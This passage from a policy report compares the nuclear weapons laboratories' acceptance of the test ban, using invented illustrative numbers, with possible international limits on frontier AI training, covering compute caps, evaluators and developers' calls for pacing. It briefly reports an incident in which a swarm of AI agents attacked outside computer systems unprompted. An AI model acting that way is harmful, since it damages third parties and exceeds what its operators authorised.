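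*S* ≥ *q* × *T*

where *S* is the value to the laboratory of the research programme on offer, *T* is the value of continued testing, and *q* is the chance that refusing will preserve testing. A laboratory that refuses keeps *T* with probability *q* and otherwise ends up with nothing, so refusal is worth *q* × *T* on average.

Suppose a full testing programme is worth 100 and the research programme is worth 40. In 1978 the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Secretary also opposed a long ban, so the directors might have put their chance of keeping tests at 70 per cent. By 1995 Congress had set a date for the last test and the president had turned down the 15 tests still allowed. Republicans had since won control of Congress, so there was still some chance of keeping tests, but it was probably no higher than 10 per cent.

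| Year | *q* (invented) | Value of refusing | Value of the offer | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1978 | 0.7 | 70 | 40 | Refuse |
| 1995 | 0.1 | 10 | 40 | Accept |

The same offer fails in 1978 and succeeds in 1995. It becomes attractive once *q* falls below 0.4 (40 divided by 100). Nobody made the laboratories such an offer in 1978, but on these numbers it would have needed to be worth at least 70 to work.

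Hecker also thought occasional tests were worth less to a laboratory than the research programme. If occasional tests are worth 25, he should prefer the research even when he is certain of getting them. This matters because occasional tests were the most that supporters of testing could realistically have won for him.

If refusal was worth only 10 to the laboratories in 1995, the rule doesn't explain why the government offered so much more. One reason is that the government wanted working weapons and would have paid for some research anyway. The other is that the directors could still do great damage to the treaty, even though they had little chance of bringing tests back. A public warning from them could have helped the treaty's opponents gather the 34 votes needed to block it. The laboratories' chance of keeping tests determined the lowest offer they should have accepted, but the president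 might pay more, depending on how badly he needed their support. The critics' case is strongest here, because the laboratories could have received a good deal more than it took to make consent worthwhile.

The simple rule ignores the work a laboratory could get if it refused and lost, since the government would still have needed someone to look after the weapons. If that smaller job is worth *F*, refusing is worth *q* × *T* + (1 − *q*) × *F*. With *F* at 20, refusal in 1995 is worth 28 (10 + 18), and accepting is still better. But *F* differed between laboratories. Under the Galvin task force's plan, Livermore risked ending up with almost nothing, while Los Alamos might have gained.

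A director could count both the country's safety and the laboratory's budget as part of *T*. The rule can therefore show that consent made sense, but not which of the two motivated the director.

### Did the money come first?

Congress stopped the tests in October 1992, seven months before Narath suggested a deal and almost three years before the directors accepted zero yield. The money therefore did not stop the tests, and at most it bought the laboratories' help in making the halt permanent.

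That is still a kind of purchase, and participants saw it that way at the time, so von Hippel's later account is not just hindsight. In the spring of 1995, before Clinton chose zero yield, he wrote that "no decision comes without its price" and described stewardship as the price of O'Leary's decision against the 15 tests. He thought it was meant to maintain both the laboratories' competence and their funding.

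The dates are harder to reconcile with a purely technical change of mind. In 1993 the laboratories were still asking for all 15 tests. By August 1995 they had none of the three large new facilities and had only begun to replace their computers. They also still wanted to test. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a 2012 recollection by Paul Robinson, who later ran Sandia, that the laboratories had asked in 1995 for a yield limit somewhat below one kiloton so they could check that the first stage of their weapons was working. This agrees with Hecker's memory of the meeting in Omaha.

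The United States had stopped building new types of warhead, which had always needed tests the most. This technical change made it easier for the directors to consent honestly, but it does not explain why they consented in the summer of 1995 rather than in 1993.

Hecker promised his support when two Energy Department officials, Charles Curtis and Victor Reis, told him what Clinton had chosen, which fits the explanation that he was obeying the president. But earlier presidents had also wanted test bans, and that had not been enough to win the laboratories' support. Livermore's director testified against a treaty that Kennedy's government had already signed, and Agnew and Batzel went to the White House to argue with Carter. They had every right to object, and Hecker would have defended their duty to give a warning. By 1995, Clinton had already refused the directors tests, and a law was about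 to end testing anyway. This suggests that they found it easier to defer once resistance had become hopeless.

### Three laboratories with different stakes

If the laboratories accepted the bargain mainly to survive, Livermore should have been the most eager, because it was in the most danger. There is some evidence that it was. Livermore's leaders cared less than Los Alamos's about keeping four-pound experiments, and by 1999 Bruce Tarter was telling senators that stewardship had "an excellent chance" of success. But Hecker called the difference over small experiments a matter of technical judgment, and Tarter attached demanding conditions to his forecast.

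Hecker ran the laboratory with the safest future, and officials turned to him for the decisive promise of support. His view of a director's duty explains his conduct better than fear of closure does. But he also cared about his laboratory's interests, and later helped Reis seek money for stewardship.

Sandia is the strongest evidence against the idea that the government bought the laboratories' consent. Narath had proposed the deal in 1993, and Sandia was to get a new centre for microelectronics. Yet in 1999 Robinson criticised the treaty more sharply than either of the other directors. In his *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* he told the senators that the remarks were his own and that he had once managed Los Alamos's defence programmes, including its nuclear testing. His experience and opinions evidently influenced him more than Sandia's part in the bargain did.

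Robinson's testimony also shows a practical weakness in the arrangement. If the government bought Sandia's support in 1993, it bought only Narath's, and his successor was not bound by it. Congress could in theory have cut Sandia's budget in response, but the country needed Sandia's engineers whatever their director said about arms control.

### What happened when budgets fell

All three laboratory directors told the Senate in 1999 that stewardship needed steady support. They had a sound technical reason to say so, because the machines they were relying on were unfinished, but they would have said the same if they were trading their consent for more money. Their statements are therefore weak evidence for either view.

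The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation in New Mexico, had made a more testable prediction in about 1996. It said the directors had "an enormous conflict of interest" in certifying the weapons every year, and expected them to use this power to protect their funding. They had an opportunity to do so when budgets fell in the years before 2010. But according to Terry Wallace, no annual letter has ever called for a return to testing. If the directors had been certifying the weapons in return for funding, one might have expected at least one of them to refuse when it was cut.

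The letters are secret, and officials can worry about a threat that a director never makes. Even so, the record is evidence against the cruder versions of the charge. So is the fact that Congress kept funding stewardship after the Senate had rejected the treaty, and under a president who did not want it ratified. By then the government had much less reason to pay for the directors' support, though it still needed somebody to maintain the weapons, and members of Congress still had laboratories and factories in their states.

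Money may also have affected the advice in a subtler way. Miller notes that the 1985 testing budget was $548 million, or about $1.65 billion in 2025 dollars. That is half of the $3.28 billion research budget he compares it with, and he expects new tests to cost substantially more. He warns that a return to testing would "decimate" the existing programme. By 2025, new tests threatened the work that laboratory scientists valued most, as a ban had in 1978.

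Schneider therefore has a point about vested interests. Outsiders had good reason to be careful with the laboratories' advice when the laboratories wanted tests, and they still do now that the advice has reversed. But a vested interest does not make the advice wrong. Miller's argument about cost would be sensible even if he had never worked at Livermore, and scientific panels that included people from outside the laboratories have reached similar conclusions about the need for tests.

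### France, Britain, China and Russia

France gave its weapons scientists both tests and a research programme. President Jacques Chirac resumed testing in the Pacific and held six tests in 1995 and 1996, while accepting that the coming treaty would ban all explosions. Work on a replacement for testing had already begun. Veiluva and his co-authors reported in April 1995 that French weapons scientists, who had worked with Livermore on laser fusion since 1981, were collaborating with it on a French laser, which became the Laser Mégajoule. In 2002 two American groups argued that both this laser and Livermore's National Ignition Facility (NIF) violated the test ban, according to Optics.org's *US groups call for NIF closure* (2002).

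France also decided to build a giant laser, although Chirac did not have to get a treaty through a US Senate where 34 opponents could block it. This weakens the idea that NIF makes sense only as a payment to Livermore. French officials may have had their own scientists to placate, and may have been copying the Americans. But the French case suggests that a nuclear power giving up tests will want expensive substitutes for them, even without a bargain like the one in Washington.

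The French settlement also resembles the one Sidney Drell was willing to accept in 1993, which allowed a last series of tests before a ban. The American laboratories got the research but none of those tests, as one would expect if they had less power to insist on testing.

British weapons scientists had even less influence. Britain had tested only in Nevada since 1962 and needed American permission for the three tests it wanted, so its designers' consent hardly mattered.

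China, like France, finished a series of tests before it stopped, conducting seven between 1993 and 1996. The Chinese government has published little about what its designers received in return. They may have given up the most, since Hecker thought the treaty's main effect was to freeze their programme. American officials now accuse China of preparing secret tests with yields of hundreds of tons. In 1995 the Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow tests of about that size.

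Russia is the best evidence that a country can stop full-scale testing without paying its laboratories generously. Moscow has not acknowledged a nuclear test since 1990, although by Hecker's account its weapons complex "suffered dramatically" after the Cold War and its scientists worried about ageing weapons just as the Americans did. The laboratory at Arzamas-16 had a fusion laser, but Russia's budget was far smaller than the American one.

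Russian weapons officials kept looking for exceptions. Schneider cites a declassified 1999 CIA brief reporting that Viktor Mikhailov, a senior atomic energy official and former minister, was pressing for hydronuclear experiments. He argued that they would help Russia maintain its weapons and design new ones within the treaty's limits. Los Alamos had also wanted such experiments until Clinton ruled them out.

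## What the case suggests for an agreement that limits AI development

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Training a model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. An international agreement could cap the size of training runs and restrict recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to design and train their successors.

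Companies would lose products they had hoped to sell. Researchers who plan training runs and look for better methods would lose much of their present work, as the bomb designers did. Government agencies that rely on the newest models would lose something too, so they have their own reasons to resist a limit, much as the Joint Chiefs resisted a test ban under Carter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (June 2026) mentioned reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

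Governments would also have to ask many of these people whether a limit was wise, so the weapons laboratories are a useful case. The comparison that follows is this report's own.

### Matching the parts

| Under the test ban | Under an AI agreement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear test | A training run above a set limit | The training run produces the model itself |
| Stockpile Stewardship | Safety research, verification and upkeep of existing models | Researchers can run an existing model as often as they like |
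| Annual certification | Signed safety assessments | A warning could cost the company sales |
| Readiness to test | Readiness to resume large training runs | Resuming could be quick |

A nuclear test destroyed the device but taught its designers something. When the United States stopped testing, it kept thousands of working weapons. A company that stopped training new models would also keep its existing ones, but customers might soon prefer a rival's, so it has more to lose from stopping than Los Alamos did.

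The effect of a limit would depend on what it covered, as it did with test bans. A rule that covered only public releases would resemble the 1963 treaty, because development could continue out of sight. Anthropic has built three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model is markedly more capable than the company's best public one.

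The 150-kiloton limit of 1974 allowed most of what weapons designers wanted to do, and a cap on compute could be just as weak if negotiators set it too high. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, so a cap at that level would have allowed most of them.

The comparison with stewardship is more encouraging. Los Alamos cannot explode a warhead to check its calculations, but AI researchers can question, test and take apart a finished model without training a new one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Models also need less upkeep than warheads because the numbers that make them up do not decay as plutonium does, although people keep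 finding new ways to misuse models.

Developers may still say that safety itself requires more powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. This could well be true, but Lawrence and Teller made a similar case for clean bombs, though the armed services had little interest in them. A government that hears this argument from a developer should ask which safety result needs a larger model, and whether the developer already uses the safety methods it has.

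The closest match to annual certification is a proposal in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier developers publish regular reports on the risks they pose and engage at least one independent evaluator. But a company executive would have the opposite incentive from a laboratory director. A director who reported a grave fault in a weapon might have brought back nuclear tests, so outsiders had reason to suspect a false alarm. An executive who reports that a model is dangerous may have to stop selling it, so outsiders should worry more about false reassurance. They should put little trust in an executive's signature unless someone else can check the evidence.

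The two cases differ most in readiness. The government has had to pay to stay ready for nuclear tests, and even a simple one could now take years to prepare. An AI company could probably switch the chips that serve its customers to training much sooner. Nobody would need to pay for readiness, but every party to the agreement would have to worry that another might suddenly resume training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests a partial remedy, which is for companies to publish how they divide their compute among different uses, though inspectors would have to confirm the figures.

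### When the substitute is also the forbidden work

Critics objected to Stewardship because it kept weapons design skills alive. Yet laser shots and computer simulations do not add new bombs to the stockpile, and designers would still find it hard to trust a radically new weapon without a nuclear test. AI research has no such barrier, because a better training method worked out in small experiments can improve every model that a company trains afterwards.

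A fixed cap on compute would weaken as AI methods improve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, states that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute a given model needs to a third every year. After two years, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. A 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests does not weaken this way, because a kiloton is the same amount of energy every year. Negotiators would have to keep lowering a compute cap or measure something else.

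Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed measuring pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a stronger model, whatever mix of compute and better methods produced it. Companies would agree on a series of limits, and no company would cross the next limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. It does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model considerably better.

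Another approach is to limit the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities and let them spend the rest on safety and on serving customers. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then companies could not use compute beyond the limit to make models safer.

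Their caution seems right. Outsiders still disagree about how much of Stockpile Stewardship is really maintenance. An AI company would have a stronger motive than the weapons laboratories to call development work maintenance, because that work could make its next product better.

Limits on research compute would also have to be strict. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

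*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, by people or by AI, and *C* is the compute available for experiments. The table applies the formula to four cases.

| Research labour | Research compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---:|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 100% |
| Unchanged | Half | 73% |
| Doubled | Half | 107% |
| Doubled | One tenth | 52% |

If a government halved research compute while AI doubled research labour, progress would be slightly faster than before. To slow progress by about half, the government would have to cut compute by nine-tenths. The exponents are rough estimates and may not hold for such deep cuts. Still, Tadepalli thinks the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute, and a limit that did not account for automated labour could fail even if everyone obeyed it.

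### What the developers have asked for

The weapons laboratories' leaders spent almost 40 years resisting test bans. Several AI developers have asked for limits before any government has imposed them.

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July, employees of several companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Its more than 1,200 signatories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the effort and said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future"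 (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slower pace now. The heads of the other leading developers supported him within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described their new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost". On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators working inside the companies. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

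On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and praised competition. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give American developers time for safety work and let them keep their commercial advantage. So the companies have endorsed limits that would let them continue most of their work, but nobody yet knows whether they would accept a limit that stopped much of it.

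No government paid for this support, and Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research for the first 14 days after training, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the restraint would cost them much.

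In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers could use older models in the meantime. The voluntary wait is evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifice without compensation, but weaker evidence that it would make a large one.

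### Fear, rivalry and regulatory capture

Amodei's stated reason is fear, and he points to AI's growing role in building its successors and to an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. The weapons designers of 1957 did not expect their bombs to act on their own, so AI developers may have a stronger reason to want limits.

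They also compete with one another. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to the others, even though all of them might prefer a slower race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how a company can ask for a law and still race until it passes. A developer may therefore value the assurance that its rivals will face the same limit more than any research grant. The weapons laboratories also worried about Soviet cheating, but they did not compete with Soviet designers for customers.

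A limit could help whoever is ahead. In 1957 Rabi saw this effect as an advantage of a test ban. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Scientific American reported that sceptics also saw business strategy in Anthropic's June appeal, which came days after the company filed confidentially to go public. A proposal isn't bad just because the leader has an interest in stopping, but those behind will notice that interest, and an international agreement needs their consent too.

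David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. Sacks would rather rely on companies' liability for the harm their products cause.

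Sacks has identified a real way to reward companies, since protection from competitors can be worth more than a subsidy and never appears in a budget. But a law could exempt small developers, and some of Amodei's terms do not look like a request for favours. He wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the new rules, and he would let states regulate more strictly in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him at length on both points. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China, which would protect American companies' lead and serve his stated aim of restraining authoritarian governments.

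### Why consent could cost more

The government was the weapons laboratories' only customer, so they had no other buyer for their tests when it wanted testing to stop. AI companies have investors and customers around the world, and governments pay for only part of what they do. A funding round in 2026 valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion. If a limit destroyed a tenth of that value, shareholders would lose about $100 billion, more than three and a half times the $27.4 billion that NNSA wants for nuclear weapons work in 2027. No plausible research programme would make up for losses of that size at several companies.

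AI companies that refuse a limit are also more likely to succeed. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. Companies with a good chance of keeping their work should demand a lot in return for giving it up, as the laboratories could have done in 1978. In 1992, Congress weakened the laboratories' bargaining position by setting a date for the last test before anyone negotiated over stewardship. A national law could weaken AI companies' position in the same way, and the companies it covered would then have a reason to want foreign developers under the same limit. But the law would not reduce foreign developers' chances of continuing their work, so it might not make them any more willing to agree.

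An AI researcher can also leave to join a rival, start a company or move abroad, whereas Livermore's designers could not easily take their secret skills to another employer. Strauss's warning about idle laboratories could therefore prove more accurate for AI than it was for bombs. Interesting permitted work might keep some researchers from joining a developer outside the agreement, which is a better reason to fund it than shareholders' losses.

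Mobility helps governments too. They can get a second opinion more easily than they could on warheads, because former AI employees and outside researchers can judge at least some of what the companies say. Some current employees also disagree with their employers. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new frontier models altogether.

The companies' political influence is harder to judge. AI executives may have less standing with senators than the laboratory directors had in 1999. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with the executives by October 2026. Their objections to a limit would then carry less weight, but their endorsement would also be less useful to a president who needed 67 Senate votes.

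### Reviewers, money and an end date

Hazel O'Leary's use of outside experts in 1993 is probably the easiest part of the case to copy. Before settling the terms, governments should ask outside reviewers which work is necessary and what it should cost. The Energy Department left both questions out when it asked JASON to review stewardship.

Access for outside reviewers is not enough if nobody else can check their evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. That concern is legitimate, as secrecy about warheads was, but the public then has to trust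 the reviewers, much as it has to trust the certification letters. An agreement could require companies to show the full evidence to a government body or an international inspectorate that keeps it confidential. The evidence might still leak, and there may be too few qualified people without ties to the companies. Anthropic says it plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, which would make it harder for one friendly reviewer to hide a problem.

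If governments pay for substitute work, they should tie the money to conduct that inspectors can check, such as staying within a compute limit and opening records, and never to what an expert says. Sandia's part in the stewardship bargain did not stop Paul Robinson from criticising the treaty, and the country was better off for hearing him. Paying for favourable testimony would also make honest support worthless, because nobody could tell it from paid support.

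If an agreement ties safety funding to compliance, cutting off a company that breaks the agreement might stop the safety work just when people need it most, and the company might not miss the money. Congress would have faced a similar problem if it had tried to punish Sandia. Governments could reduce this danger by placing some of the research in universities and public institutes, and by punishing companies with fines or the loss of access to chips instead. The agreement would have to guarantee researchers at those institutions access to the companies' models.

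If governments pay for a move to permitted work, an end date matters because research programmes gain supporters who resist cuts. The stewardship planners spoke of ten years, but the weapons budget is still growing three decades later. The 2010 deal over New START added more money, although the treaty barely affected the laboratories' work. Governments could reduce the payments each year and stop them on a fixed date, unless outside reviewers found a specific remaining need. They would have to fund inspection separately for as long as the limit on AI development lasted.

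A deadline could also give companies a reason to comply until the last payment and then leave. Tarter at Livermore worried about unreliable funding, and an AI safety team that expected to lose its budget would find it hard to recruit. The deadline should therefore fall only after inspectors have shown that they can detect a large forbidden training run. If they cannot do that by then, paying the companies more would not solve the problem.
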